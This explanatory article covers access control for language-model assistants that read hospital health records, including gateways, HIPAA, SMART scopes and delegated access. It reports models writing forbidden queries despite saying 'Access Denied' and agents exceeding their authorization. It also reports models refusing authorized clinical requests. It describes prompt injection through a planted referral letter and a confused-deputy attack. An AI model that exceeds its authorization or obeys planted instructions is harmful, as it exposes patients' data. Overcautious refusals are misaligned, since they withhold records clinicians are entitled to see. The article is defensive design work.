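# Controlling what patient data a language model can retrieve: role-based and attribute-based access rules at the API gateway

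## How a language model reaches patient records, and where access can be checked

Hospitals keep patients' charts in an electronic health record (EHR), which stores test results, prescriptions, clinical notes and much of the information used for billing. Hospitals and their software suppliers have recently begun connecting language models to the EHR. A clinician or administrator types a question in ordinary language, an application fetches material from the chart, and a language model uses it to write an answer. The application, called the assistant, is software built around a language model that requests patient data on someone's behalf.

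The model can use or repeat anything the connection returns, so someone has to decide which records may leave the EHR, for which person and which task, before the model receives them. One place to enforce that decision is the API gateway, a server between the assistant and the clinical data that every request and response passes through. An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.

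### Two users and one chart

In a hypothetical hospital, a cardiologist and a billing clerk use the same assistant, and both have reason to look up the same patient. The patient's chart holds 1,240 laboratory results and 60 clinical notes. One result is an HIV viral load (the amount of virus in the blood), and one note comes from an addiction clinic. The medication list includes an antiretroviral, a drug used against HIV.

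The cardiologist is about to see the patient and asks whether kidney function has changed since she raised the dose of a diuretic in September. The clerk asks why the insurer refused to pay for an echocardiogram in October. Neither question is about HIV or addiction. But the cardiologist has reason to see the antiretroviral, because some of these drugs raise the blood levels of statins and anticoagulants that she might prescribe, and hiding it from her could do harm. The clerk has no such reason, but hiding the HIV diagnosis from him takes more than one rule. If the gateway withholds the viral load, the drug is still on the medication list, and either may also appear in any of the 60 notes.

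### One request, from question to answer

Outside software commonly reads charts through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7 that represents clinical data as typed records and lets programs read them over a web API. A Patient record holds demographic details, an Observation holds a laboratory result or a vital sign, and a MedicationRequest holds a prescription. A clinical note is usually shared as a DocumentReference, which has typed fields for the author and date and holds everything else as free text.

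1. She signs in, and the hospital's authorization server issues the assistant an access token, a signed, expiring credential that goes with each request and states who is asking and what the hospital has granted. The server can refuse the token, or grant less than the assistant asked for.

2. The assistant sends her question to the model, with a list of functions that the model may call. The model has no connection of its own to the EHR. It returns a structured request, for instance a call to a function that searches laboratory results, with the patient and the test filled in. The assistant's code can check those values, and can insist on the patient whose chart is open.

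3. The assistant turns the call into a FHIR query and sends it to the gateway with the token. The gateway verifies the token's signature and expiry, compares the query with what the token permits, and applies the hospital's rules. It can pass the query on, narrow it or refuse it.

4. The FHIR server runs the query against the EHR, and may apply the EHR's own permissions. How much these help depends on whether the query arrives under the cardiologist's identity or under one that belongs to the software.

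5. The results come back through the gateway, which can remove whole records or mask single fields. This is the last point at which the gateway can keep data from the assistant and its model.

6. The assistant copies the results into the model's context, the text from which the model works. The model writes an answer or calls for more data, in which case steps 2 to 5 run again.

7. The assistant displays the answer. Software can scan it first for material that should not appear, but by then the model has already received that material, and so has any outside company that hosts the model.

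Step 3 matters because the same question can produce very different queries. `Observation?patient=4471&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-09-01` returns the patient's creatinine results since September, probably a handful of records (2160-0 is the standard laboratory code for creatinine, a marker of kidney function). `Observation?patient=4471&category=laboratory` returns all 1,240 of the patient's laboratory results, including the HIV viral load. The model could answer the cardiologist's question with either set of results. Which query the assistant sends depends on how its developer designed the search function and on what the model fills in. A gateway that checks only whether a cardiologist may read laboratory results will allow both queries.

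### Decision points, enforcement points and least privilege

Access control systems separate the decision point, which evaluates the policy, from the enforcement point, which carries out the decision. The gateway is an enforcement point. The decision point may run inside the gateway or as a separate service that the gateway calls on each request.

*Towards a HIPAA Compliant Agentic AI System in Healthcare* (Neupane, Mittal and Rahimi, 2025) describes a decision point built for language model systems. It compares facts about the user, the record, the action and the circumstances with the stored policies. At the first match, it permits the request and returns any obligations, such as logging the access or masking identifiers. If nothing matches, it refuses the request. Decisions took an average of 12.3 milliseconds over 200 simulated requests, too short a delay for someone waiting for a language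 model's answer to notice. They would probably take longer in a working hospital, because its rules require looking up facts that a simulation can supply in advance, such as whether a cardiologist is treating the patient.

An access decision can be enforced only if the enforcement point is able to carry it out. To enforce "allow, but without the HIV result", a gateway must be able to open a FHIR response, find the HIV result and remove it. A gateway that can only pass or block whole responses must either send the cardiologist everything, including the HIV result, or send nothing.

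Neupane and colleagues put their checks in middleware that intercepts everything entering or leaving the model, including text that a clinician pastes into the conversation. A hospital can run this middleware alongside a gateway in front of the EHR. The gateway never handles pasted text, but it covers every application that reads records through it, even a carelessly built one, and it acts before the data reaches the application.

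The rules aim for least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its present task needs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, set out this principle for computer systems in general. Under it, the cardiologist's question would open only the recent kidney results and the medication list, and the clerk's would open only the claim, the insurer's reply and any documentation the insurer found inadequate. The principle is hard to apply here because hospitals tend to set permissions by job, which changes every few years, while an assistant's task changes with each question.

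### What US law requires

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations set the federal minimum. They bind providers, insurers and their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. They cover protected health information, which is individually identifiable information, in any form, about a person's health, care or payment for care. The clerk's refused claim and the viral load both fall under that definition. A company that hosts the model and receives chart data on the hospital's behalf is a business associate and needs a contract with the hospital. Neupane and colleagues make a valid contract one of the conditions that their decision point tests on each request.

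The access-control standard in HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to limit access to "persons or software programs" that have access rights, which covers both the assistant and the people who use it. The hospital must give each user a unique identifier and have a procedure for obtaining data in an emergency. Automatic logoff and encryption are "addressable", meaning that a hospital may adopt a reasonable alternative if it documents why. A separate standard on audit controls requires mechanisms that record activity. Neither standard specifies how narrow a person's access rights should be.

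The Privacy Rule's "minimum necessary" standard covers that question. It requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit the protected health information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum the purpose requires. The standard applies in full to the clerk, whose purpose is payment. The hospital would find it hard to justify an assistant that retrieved all 60 notes to explain one refused echocardiogram.

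The minimum necessary rule applies differently to the cardiologist, because it exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment (45 CFR 164.502(b)(2)). If she asks another hospital for the patient's entire chart, the rule does not limit the request. Reading her own hospital's chart is classed as a "use", which the exemption does not mention, and a separate provision requires the hospital to identify which staff need which categories of information. But the hospital writes that policy itself, and guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) allows policies that open whole charts to treating clinicians where the hospital can justify it. Her assistant could therefore very likely fetch all 1,240 results and all 60 notes within the rule, so restricting it to least privilege during treatment is largely a design choice.

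There is still a fair case for giving an assistant narrower access than the clinician who uses it. A cardiologist who opens a chart mostly reads the parts she needs and doesn't pass on what she skims. An assistant with the same rights loads everything the query returned into the model's context, and the model may then copy the addiction-clinic note into a referral letter that nobody reads closely. But, as with the antiretroviral, a rule may withhold a record that the treating clinician needs, and she may not know it is missing.

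European law is stricter here. The General Data Protection Regulation permits the processing of health data for medical care, but its data-minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, with no exemption for treatment. A hospital in Lyon would have to justify why its cardiologist's assistant retrieved the addiction-clinic note. Clinicians still judge what is necessary for treatment, and they often interpret it broadly.

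### Pending changes to the rules

HHS proposed a substantial revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025 but has not finalized it. The government's regulatory agenda now lists the revision as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, while the previous agenda projected May 2026, according to the law firm McDermott's client alert *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out that such dates are non-binding planning estimates. The existing rule remains in force.

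The EHR Association, the record-system vendors' trade group, also objects to the drafting. In *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (November 2026), it complains that the proposal would require encryption consistent with "prevailing cryptographic standards", and passwords consistent with current authoritative recommendations, without naming the standards or the authorities. A hospital building a gateway today has to follow the existing rule, and would be sensible to encrypt the traffic whether or not encryption stays addressable.

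The Privacy Rule, by contrast, has just changed. HHS published a final rule on 19 November 2026 that takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). Much of the rule concerns patients' access to their own records, and it halves the deadline for providing that access to 15 days. It also formally defines "electronic health record" (EHR) broadly enough to include imaging, laboratory and billing data, and records that staff consult as well as those they create. Under that definition, the clerk and the cardiologist are both reading the EHR, even if the hospital keeps claims and charts in separate products.

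HHS's original 2021 proposal for this rule also included a new exception to the minimum necessary standard, for care coordination and case management of individual patients by providers and health plans. Anyone writing access rules for case managers should first check whether the final text includes that exception.

### How far the connections have come

Hospitals can already buy products that connect a language model to patient records. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reports, for example, that OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare has a read-only link to charts in Epic, the largest US hospital record system, and that UCSF Health is piloting the link.

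Epic intends to open a more general route in 2027 using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which language model applications call outside tools and data sources. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) reports that Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, said at a conference session in November that the company would build incoming and outgoing connections at the same time. An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks in several steps. Outgoing connections let agents built in Epic reach other software, and incoming connections let outside agents call into Epic. Papajani gave no release month for incoming connections and did not specify which clinical or administrative functions they would expose.

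Brendan Keeler, who leads the interoperability practice at the consultancy HTD Health, answered at the same session that "MCP is just an API" and would inherit the limits of whatever the EHR makes accessible. He was cautioning developers who hope that MCP will give them more to work with. For access control, this limit is mostly helpful, because an MCP server on top of a FHIR API cannot return what the API withholds, so a gateway beneath it keeps working. But if the API would return all 1,240 laboratory results to a billing clerk's assistant, putting MCP on top would not narrow them.

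Keeler also observed that software that clicks through screens as a person would can sometimes reach more of a workflow than an API allows, giving developers a reason to build it when the API lacks a function they need. Seth Howard, Epic's head of research and development, replied that direct connections are faster and cheaper to run. An agent of this kind reads whatever its user's screen shows and sends no FHIR query, so a gateway in front of the FHIR server cannot check its access. Developers may turn to this approach if the gateway's rules are so strict that the assistant becomes useless.

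Epic leaves it to patients and health systems to decide which applications get access. "We can't be the gatekeepers of every application," Howard said. A hospital that connects an assistant will therefore have to write most of the access rules itself.

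## Why the model should not decide who may see what

Once a hospital has written its access rules, it has to choose what will apply them. Suppose one rule bars billing clerks from seeing laboratory results. The simplest design puts the rule and the user's job in the model's prompt and relies on the model to refuse. A second design adds another model, which classifies each query from the first as "allowed" or "denied". In a third, an ordinary program looks up the clerk's role and the requested record type in a table. This check is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same answer, and it can run at the gateway, outside both models.

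The first two designs need little engineering and accept rules in plain English, but they make mistakes. Researchers have measured their error rates several times.

### Rules in the prompt, and a second model as checker

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison of these two designs. It uses Spider and BIRD, two public collections of databases that pair English questions with correct queries in SQL, the standard database language. It gave every database four roles. The first could read everything, the second only some of the tables, the third only selected columns of every table, and the fourth a few non-sensitive tables. A deterministic program marked each question "permit" or "deny" for each role, depending on whether the tables and columns open to that role were enough to answer it. This produced about 19,600 cases from Spider and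 35,800 from BIRD.

In the one-step setting, a single model received the question, the database's structure and the access policy, and either wrote the query or refused. In the two-step setting, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy, and GPT-4o-mini then checked the query against it. The table shows precision, recall and F1 for refusals when the prompt contained no worked examples. Precision is the share of refusals that were correct, recall is the share of forbidden requests that the system refused, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

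| Model writing the query | Spider, one step | Spider, two steps | BIRD, one step | BIRD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.912 / 0.708 / 0.797 | 0.893 / 0.862 / 0.877 | 0.649 / 0.762 / 0.701 | 0.775 / 0.947 / 0.852 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | 0.759 / 0.919 / 0.832 | 0.898 / 0.868 / 0.883 | 0.636 / 0.936 / 0.757 | 0.773 / 0.948 / 0.851 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.935 / 0.577 / 0.713 | 0.866 / 0.876 / 0.871 | 0.511 / 0.830 / 0.633 | 0.766 / 0.927 / 0.839 |
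| Mistral 7B | 0.642 / 0.561 / 0.599 | 0.909 / 0.842 / 0.874 | 0.502 / 0.613 / 0.552 | 0.769 / 0.869 / 0.816 |

The second model raised F1 in every row, but recall matters more for confidentiality. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles on Spider, recall was 0.862, so the system would let through 138 of every 1,000 forbidden requests. That is less than half the 292 it would let through in one step, but still far too many for patient records. When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the query, adding the second model raised the number from 81 to 132. Two-step recall on Spider was similar whichever model wrote the query, probably because the same model did the checking each time.

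The results also depended on details that a hospital might change without much thought. When the researchers added a few worked examples to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's two-step recall on BIRD fell from 0.947 to 0.623. Longer policies also reduced accuracy. Two-step F1 on BIRD was 0.90 with short policies of about 2,700 characters, but 0.69 with long ones of about 22,700. Recall stayed high, but precision dropped from 0.863 to 0.534, so nearly half of the refusals were wrong. (The paper also lists a 33% leakage rate for the long policies, which is hard to reconcile with their recall of 0.974.) In the one-step setting, recall fell instead, from 0.918 to 0.687. A hospital's policy, with dozens of job roles and many kinds of record, would probably be at least as long as the long policies in this test.

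Smaller models occasionally began a reply with "Access Denied" and then wrote the forbidden SQL query anyway. If the assistant's software ran any SQL it found in the reply, the refusal would have no effect.

Klisura and colleagues also ran both designs on OrgAccess, a set of workplace requests that a model must grant in full, grant in part or reject. The clerk's case often calls for partial access, since he may need most of a record with one field removed. GPT-4o-mini was very bad at recognising when to grant partial access. Even with the second step, its F1 for partial access was 0.12 on the easiest cases and 0.06 on the hardest. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, also struggles when several permissions interact.

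### Training the model to respect permissions

In their third setting, Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labelled examples to teach it the permissions. Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on Spider, reached an F1 of 0.933 on new Spider cases, the best result in the study. Its F1 was 0.663 on BIRD, which it had not been trained on. It had learned to handle databases and policies like those in its training data, and a hospital changes both whenever it adds a department or a record type.

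*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) addresses models fine-tuned on an organisation's own restricted data, which can repeat that data to anyone without a query passing through a gateway. The method ties parts of the model's training to groups of records that require the same credentials. This protects data the model has absorbed, which a gateway cannot do. But it separates broad domains, such as finance and healthcare, whereas the clerk and the cardiologist work in the same hospital and read the same chart. *sudoLLM* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues) trains a model to release sensitive information only when a subtle signal in the query marks the user as authorised, so another component still has to decide who gets the signal.

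A hospital can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping patient records out of the model's training data and fetching them through the gateway when someone asks.

### Results from stronger models

The models that Klisura and colleagues tested were small and are now old. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on stronger models. On Spider, GPT-4o-mini violated the access rules on 17.0% of requests and GPT-5 on 2.6%. GPT-5 did worse on harder databases, with 10.5% on BIRD and 17.8% on LiveSQLBench, which imitates business systems. These are shares of all requests, including permitted ones, so they are not comparable with the recall figures above.

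In that test, Fei and colleagues also counted a violation when the model should have refused but instead wrote a query that used only permitted columns. Such queries made up about 65% of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD. They expose no forbidden data, but the user may get a plausible answer to a different question. A deterministic check would block the other 35% of violations but let these queries through.

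*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from several developers, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as agents that send messages and edit files. It used 135 pairs of scenarios with the same user request but one changed fact about authority, so that the model should act in one scenario and refuse in the other. The models refused 40% of unauthorized requests when the researchers withheld that fact, as some popular agent software does, and 86% when the researchers supplied the user's permissions and labelled the source of each document. But even with this information, the models failed to carry out 37% of authorized requests. Some of these failures came from the test's five-turn limit, and others occurred because the model refused material that looked sensitive even though the permissions allowed it. A smaller set of hospital scenarios showed the same pattern.

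Newer models still exceed their authorization. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19%.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compares a rule in the prompt with a check outside the model, using 200 tasks in which a model had to choose a software tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an unauthorized tool 68.5% of the time with no rule and 11.5% of the time with the rule in its prompt. When a proxy removed the unauthorized tools from the list beforehand, the rate was zero. The advantage of this design is that it guarantees that result, since a model cannot choose a tool it is not offered.

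### What a better model would not fix

Many of these errors look like ordinary mistakes in reading and reasoning. The fall from 17.0% to 2.6% on Spider suggests that better models will keep making fewer of them, so an objection to model-based decisions based only on today's error rates might no longer hold in a year or two. Three other objections do not depend on how well the model reasons.

A language model receives the hospital's rules, the user's question and the retrieved records as one sequence of text, and has to infer which parts carry authority. Siu and colleagues placed false statements of authority inside documents, and models followed them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, so training evidently helps, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants of permission. An attacker who plants such text in a record, such as a scanned referral letter (known as prompt injection),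 can also keep rewording it until it works. A program that only compares the user's role with the record type is not exposed to this attack, because it does not process the text of the letter.

A model also cannot verify who is typing. If a clerk writes that he is covering for the cardiologist this afternoon, the model has no evidence beyond his sentence. The gateway can check the signature on his access token, and the check fails if anyone has altered the token. The assistant can then pass the verified role to the model, as the SudoBench software did, but by that point a system outside the model has already established who the clerk is and could apply the access rule with one more lookup.

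A model's access decisions are also harder to verify than those of a deterministic rule. A hospital with 40 job roles and 150 record types has 6,000 combinations, and a program can run every one through the rule before the system goes live. Nobody can list every conversation a model might face, so testing it yields only an estimate. If a model refuses all of 1,000 forbidden test requests, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's true failure rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 disclosures in every 10,000 forbidden requests, and the estimate holds only while real requests resemble the test ones.

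Deterministic checks also go wrong. An administrator may write the wrong rule or leave a former clerk's account active, and the gateway will then repeat the mistake on every request. But staff can reproduce the error, trace it to a line in the policy, and fix that line to correct every later decision. If a model wrongly permits one request in 300, staff have no comparable line to fix.

### The case for a model's judgment

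Some policies are too vague to enforce with a lookup table. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes strict policies, which can be stated exactly, from fuzzy ones. It also distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model's judgment. A simple program can enforce a strict policy such as a list of forbidden words, but a trained model is better than any word list at enforcing a fuzzy one such as "prevent hateful speech". Baracaldo accepts soft enforcement as the best available for policies that are fuzzy by nature.

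Baracaldo objects to soft enforcement of strict policies, which she calls "Pretty Please" enforcement when it consists of asking the model in its prompt to comply. One system she criticizes is GuardAgent, in which a second model guards the first. *GuardAgent* (2024) tests the system on intensive-care data with rules that list the columns open to physicians, nurses and administrators. A table could enforce such strict rules exactly. Baracaldo also advises against using the same model to guard itself, because an attack that fools the model may well fool it again when it acts as the guard.

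Hospitals have both strict rules, such as "Billing clerks may not read laboratory results", and fuzzy ones, such as HIPAA's requirement to limit data to the minimum necessary for a purpose. In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar point out that simple filtering by clearance level can cause its own performance and privacy problems. A filter that treats all laboratory results alike will either show a billing clerk too much or withhold the one result the insurer wants to see.

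Nowrozy, Ahmed and Wang (2025), in *GPT, ontology, and CAABAC*, make perhaps the fullest case for letting a model interpret such policies. They gave ChatGPT-4 the text of three Australian privacy and health-record laws and about 120 scenarios in which someone asks for access to a patient's record. The model could grant access, deny it or recommend what the person should do next. If a doctor wanted a record for a clinical study, for instance, it might recommend obtaining the patient's informed consent and approval from an ethics committee. Such advice is more useful than a bare refusal, and few rule tables would produce it.

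Human graders gave the answers near-perfect scores for direct care, consultants and allied health. Scores were lower for emergency services, mental health, home care and deliberately misleading situations, where the policies are less clear. This weakens the argument for using a model, because unclear policies are the reason for wanting its judgment. The scenarios also contained no real conflicts between people's access rights, and the model relied on unverified descriptions, including a statement that the doctor had security clearance. Nowrozy and colleagues require a person to sign off each decision. They consider the method too slow for time-critical use and more promising for reviewing decisions afterwards.

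### Letting the model narrow access

A model can still contribute to access decisions if its output can only restrict what the deterministic rules allow. If it misjudges a request, the user may miss a record she was entitled to see, but nobody will see one the rules forbid.

The model is most useful for writing the query. The rules may permit the cardiologist to read all 1,240 laboratory results, but the model can use her question to request only the few creatinine values since September. If it requests too much, the gateway's rules still set the limit. Including the user's permissions in the prompt also helps, although the prompt does not enforce them. Fei and colleagues note that a check that only rejects queries leaves the user without an answer, while a model given the policy may find a permitted query that serves the same purpose. The gateway can help by returning a reason with each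 refusal, so that the assistant can try a narrower query or tell the clerk whom to ask.

SudoBench suggests that letting a model veto requests the rules allow would keep clinicians from records they are entitled to see. Its models refused authorized requests when the material looked sensitive, and most of a patient's chart looks sensitive. Having the model flag doubtful requests for a privacy officer is safer for care, because the cardiologist still gets her results while someone reviews the request. Models can also help people draft the rules, if someone reviews each draft and the gateway then applies the approved text as a fixed rule.

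## Whose authority the request carries: user sign-in, service accounts and scopes

A rule such as "billing clerks may not read laboratory results" works only if the gateway can detect that the assistant is making a request on a billing clerk's behalf. That depends on the identity attached to the assistant's queries, which the hospital chooses when it connects the assistant.

With delegated access, the clerk signs in and the assistant acts under his permissions. With a service account, the assistant signs in as itself, with its own permissions, and the EHR has no record of who typed the question. A hospital can also combine the two by having the assistant sign in as itself and pass on the clerk's identity. The gateway then permits only what both sets of permissions allow.

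Oracle's *Authorization Framework*, the sign-in documentation for another large US record system, provides service accounts for automated processes that act for no particular user. Only some of Oracle's APIs accept them. A nightly job that checks every new potassium result is a suitable use, because no user is present to sign in. Developers may be tempted to use a service account for an interactive assistant too, because a single credential then serves every user.

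| Identity on the request | If someone misleads the assistant | If someone steals the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated access | It can fetch what the signed-in user may read, within the limits of the token | The thief has one user's access until the token expires |
| Service account | It can fetch anything the account may read, whoever is asking | The thief has the whole account until someone replaces the secret |
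| Service account plus the user's name as plain text | It can fetch what the named user may read, if the assistant names the right one | The thief can name any user |
| Service account plus a signed token for the user | It can fetch only what both the account and the user may read | The thief also needs a user's token |

The last two rows differ only in how the gateway identifies the user. If the assistant adds "user: j.moreau" to each request, the gateway has to trust the assistant. If it adds a token that the hospital's authorization server signed, the gateway can check the signature itself.

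### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer rights induces to act for them. Suppose the hospital gives the assistant a service account that can read every chart, because the cardiologists need it. When the clerk asks for the patient's latest viral load, the EHR checks the service account's permissions, which include laboratory results, and returns the number. The clerk gets a result he could not have opened himself, without anyone stealing a password or forging a token.

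FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* traces the problem to ambiguity about whose authority a server is using. Delegated access removes this ambiguity because the EHR applies the clerk's own permissions to the query. The assistant's developer could instead add a check on the clerk's role, but the protection would then depend on the code of every assistant the hospital connects.

Delegated access does not stop prompt injection. Suppose an attacker's referral letter in the patient's chart contains an instruction to look up a different patient. The attacker has no rights in the EHR, but the assistant has the cardiologist's, so it can become a confused deputy, using her rights on the attacker's behalf. The lookup can succeed only if her token grants access to other patients' charts.

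### A SMART launch, step by step

SMART App Launch is HL7's standard for connecting applications to FHIR servers, and the usual way to set up delegated access. It builds on OAuth 2.0, a general standard that lets a person authorize an application without giving it her password. The cardiologist's launch goes like this:

1. She opens the chart of patient 4471 and clicks the assistant's button. The EHR opens the assistant's web page and passes it the FHIR server's address and a launch code, such as `abc123`, that stands for her current session.

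2. The assistant reads a configuration file on the FHIR server to find the hospital's authorization server.

3. The assistant sends her browser there with its own ID, the launch code, the access it wants, a random value and the address of the FHIR server it means to query. Oracle's authorization server rejects requests that omit this address. Without it, an untrustworthy FHIR server could point to the genuine authorization server and trick the assistant into handing over a valid token.

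4. The authorization server confirms who she is, decides what to grant, and sends her browser back with a one-time code and the same random value. The assistant checks the value to make sure that the reply belongs to its own request.

5. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token. The reply also lists the access granted, the token's lifetime in seconds and the patient, as `"patient": "4471"`.

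If she had started the assistant from its own website, no chart would be open. The assistant would then request `launch/patient`, and the server would normally have her pick a patient during sign-in.

### Reading a scope

The assistant requests access using scopes, short strings with a fixed format. For example, `patient/Observation.rs` requests permission to read and search Observation records for the patient in context. The letters after the dot come from the sequence c, r, u, d, s, for create, read, update, delete and search. Reading fetches one record by its ID, while searching finds all records that match some criteria. Version 1 of the standard used `.read` instead of `.rs`, and many systems still accept it.

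The part before the slash sets whose data the scope covers:

- `patient/` covers a single patient. The scope does not identify the patient, which is why the launch has to.
- `user/` covers everything the signed-in user may access. `user/Observation.rs` would supply a feed of new laboratory results across all of a doctor's patients.
- `system/` covers what the software itself may access, with no user involved. A hospital-wide alert engine might hold `system/Observation.rs`.

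In a scope such as `patient/*.rs`, the asterisk takes the place of the record type and means every type. HL7's *Smart App Launch Implementation Guide* warns that this includes types the server adds later, and gives genetic data as an example. A hospital that grants this scope today may therefore be granting access to data it does not yet hold. Oracle does not support such wildcards and requires applications to request each type by name.

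Since version 2, a scope can also include a search restriction. For example, `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` covers laboratory results but not vital signs. The full form also includes the address of the code system that defines "laboratory". HL7 still classes some restrictions as experimental, including those that refer to a named set of codes, which would be the natural way to limit a scope to kidney tests.

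A program can bundle several FHIR queries into one request, called a batch. No scope covers the batch itself, and HL7 advises checking each query inside it. A gateway that checks only the outer request could let through a search for clinical notes bundled with a permitted search for creatinine.

### The narrowest scopes that would work

To answer her question about kidney function, the cardiologist's assistant needs laboratory results and prescriptions for one patient:

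```
launch openid fhirUser
patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory
patient/MedicationRequest.rs
```

The first line ties the token to the open chart and gives the assistant a signed statement of the user's identity. The other two lines grant access to the data. Without a scope for DocumentReference, the assistant cannot use the token to open any of the 60 notes.

The clerk's assistant needs the bill and the insurer's decision, which FHIR represents as Claim and ClaimResponse records (if the hospital makes its billing data available through FHIR at all):

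```
launch openid fhirUser
patient/Claim.rs
patient/ClaimResponse.rs
```

These scopes give access to all of the patient's claims. The hospital probably billed for both the viral load test and the addiction-clinic visit, so the clerk's assistant could learn of them without reading a laboratory result or a note. The scope grammar would allow a restriction to one claim number, if the server supports it and the assistant knows the number at sign-in.

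Developers often find `user/*.rs` more convenient, because it never blocks a query the user could make herself. To compare its reach, suppose the hospital holds 300,000 charts and lets its cardiologists open any of them.

| Scopes in the cardiologist's token | Charts within reach | Laboratory results for patient 4471 | Notes for patient 4471 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The narrow set above | 1 | 1,240 | 0 |
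| `patient/*.rs` | 1 | 1,240 | 60 |
| `user/*.rs` | 300,000 | 1,240 | 60 |

Most of the benefit comes from changing the prefix to `patient/`. With either `patient/` token, the server will not return another patient's chart, so the instruction planted in the referral letter fails.

Even the narrow set includes the HIV viral load. The assistant could request creatinine alone, with `patient/Observation.rs?code=2160-0`, but it has to request its scopes at sign-in, before she has asked anything. If her next question were about potassium, a creatinine-only token would not cover it. Scopes therefore work well as limits for a whole session, and the gateway's own rules have to narrow each query within those limits.

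### What a scope leaves to the server

The clerk and the cardiologist may both receive tokens with the same scope, `user/*.rs`, which HL7 defines as full access relative to the user's underlying permissions. HL7 points out that neither SMART nor FHIR provides a way to model those permissions. The rule that clerks may not read laboratory results therefore has to be stored elsewhere, either in the EHR or in the policies that the gateway's decision point consults. If it is in neither, the clerk can use the token to read every laboratory result in the hospital.

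A scope can only restrict access. The server may still refuse a query that the scopes allow, or leave records out of the results. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, divides the work similarly: the authorization server establishes who someone is and what they were granted, and the server holding the data decides whether policy allows the particular call.

With delegated access, the hospital can reuse the permissions that already govern what its staff see in the EHR. A service account doesn't allow this, because the EHR checks only that account's policy. The gateway must then hold a complete set of rules for clerks, cardiologists and every other job role, and someone must keep those rules consistent with the EHR's.

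### How ChatGPT connects to Epic

The link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, uses delegated access. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that each user signs in with their own Epic account. The read-only connection cannot override Epic's restrictions on a chart.

Two sets of administrators control the connection between ChatGPT and Epic. The hospital's Epic team enables OpenAI's application and confirms which FHIR APIs it can use and which users have access. The ChatGPT administrator then chooses which workspace roles may use the connection, but this doesn't give anyone additional permissions in Epic. OpenAI has hospitals try the connection on synthetic records before they link it to real charts.

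This design works well for the clerk who asks for a viral load, because his assistant can read only what Epic already shows him. It appears to protect less against the planted instruction. OpenAI's sample prompts include a request to summarize a patient's recent history, with the patient identified by record number or full name. An assistant with a token for patient 4471 could not answer a question about patient 5208. So unless users sign in again for each patient, the connection must have the equivalent of `user/` scopes for the record types that the hospital approved. OpenAI's guide does not list the scopes, but it describes one sign-in per connection, not one per patient.

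In the hypothetical hospital, this would raise the number of charts the assistant can reach from one to 300,000. An instruction hidden in a note could send the assistant to any of them. An honest mistake could also send it to the wrong chart, because a mistyped record number may belong to another real patient and two patients may have the same name. When the EHR supplies the patient at launch, nobody has to type an identifier.

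User-level access is still useful. Without it, a cardiologist preparing for a clinic of 14 patients would have to launch the assistant from 14 charts. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) also describes a second layout, available in some deployments, that places ChatGPT inside the EHR's own screen. Launching it there could supply the open chart and a token for that patient alone. A hospital considering this layout should ask whether the token is limited to that patient, because an assistant displayed beside one patient's chart can still hold a token for every chart.

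OpenAI reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, based on 4,363 ratings of answers that drew on EHR data. The physicians were rating the answers, so the figure doesn't show how much of the chart the connection retrieved or whether it needed to retrieve that much.

A hospital that keeps user-level tokens can recover some of the lost protection at its gateway, for instance by refusing queries about patients the user is not treating. This works only if the queries pass through the gateway. The ChatGPT administrator enters the FHIR server's address during setup, and a hospital would presumably have to enter its gateway's address instead. OpenAI asks hospitals with nonstandard configurations to arrange this with its account team.

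### How long a token lasts

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The main protection against theft is a short lifetime, and Oracle's tokens expire after 570 seconds. A thief who copied one from a log file the moment it was issued and sent ten queries a second could make 5,700 queries before it expired. With a `user/` token, those queries could retrieve the laboratory results of 5,700 patients, whereas a token for patient 4471 would give access only to that patient's chart.

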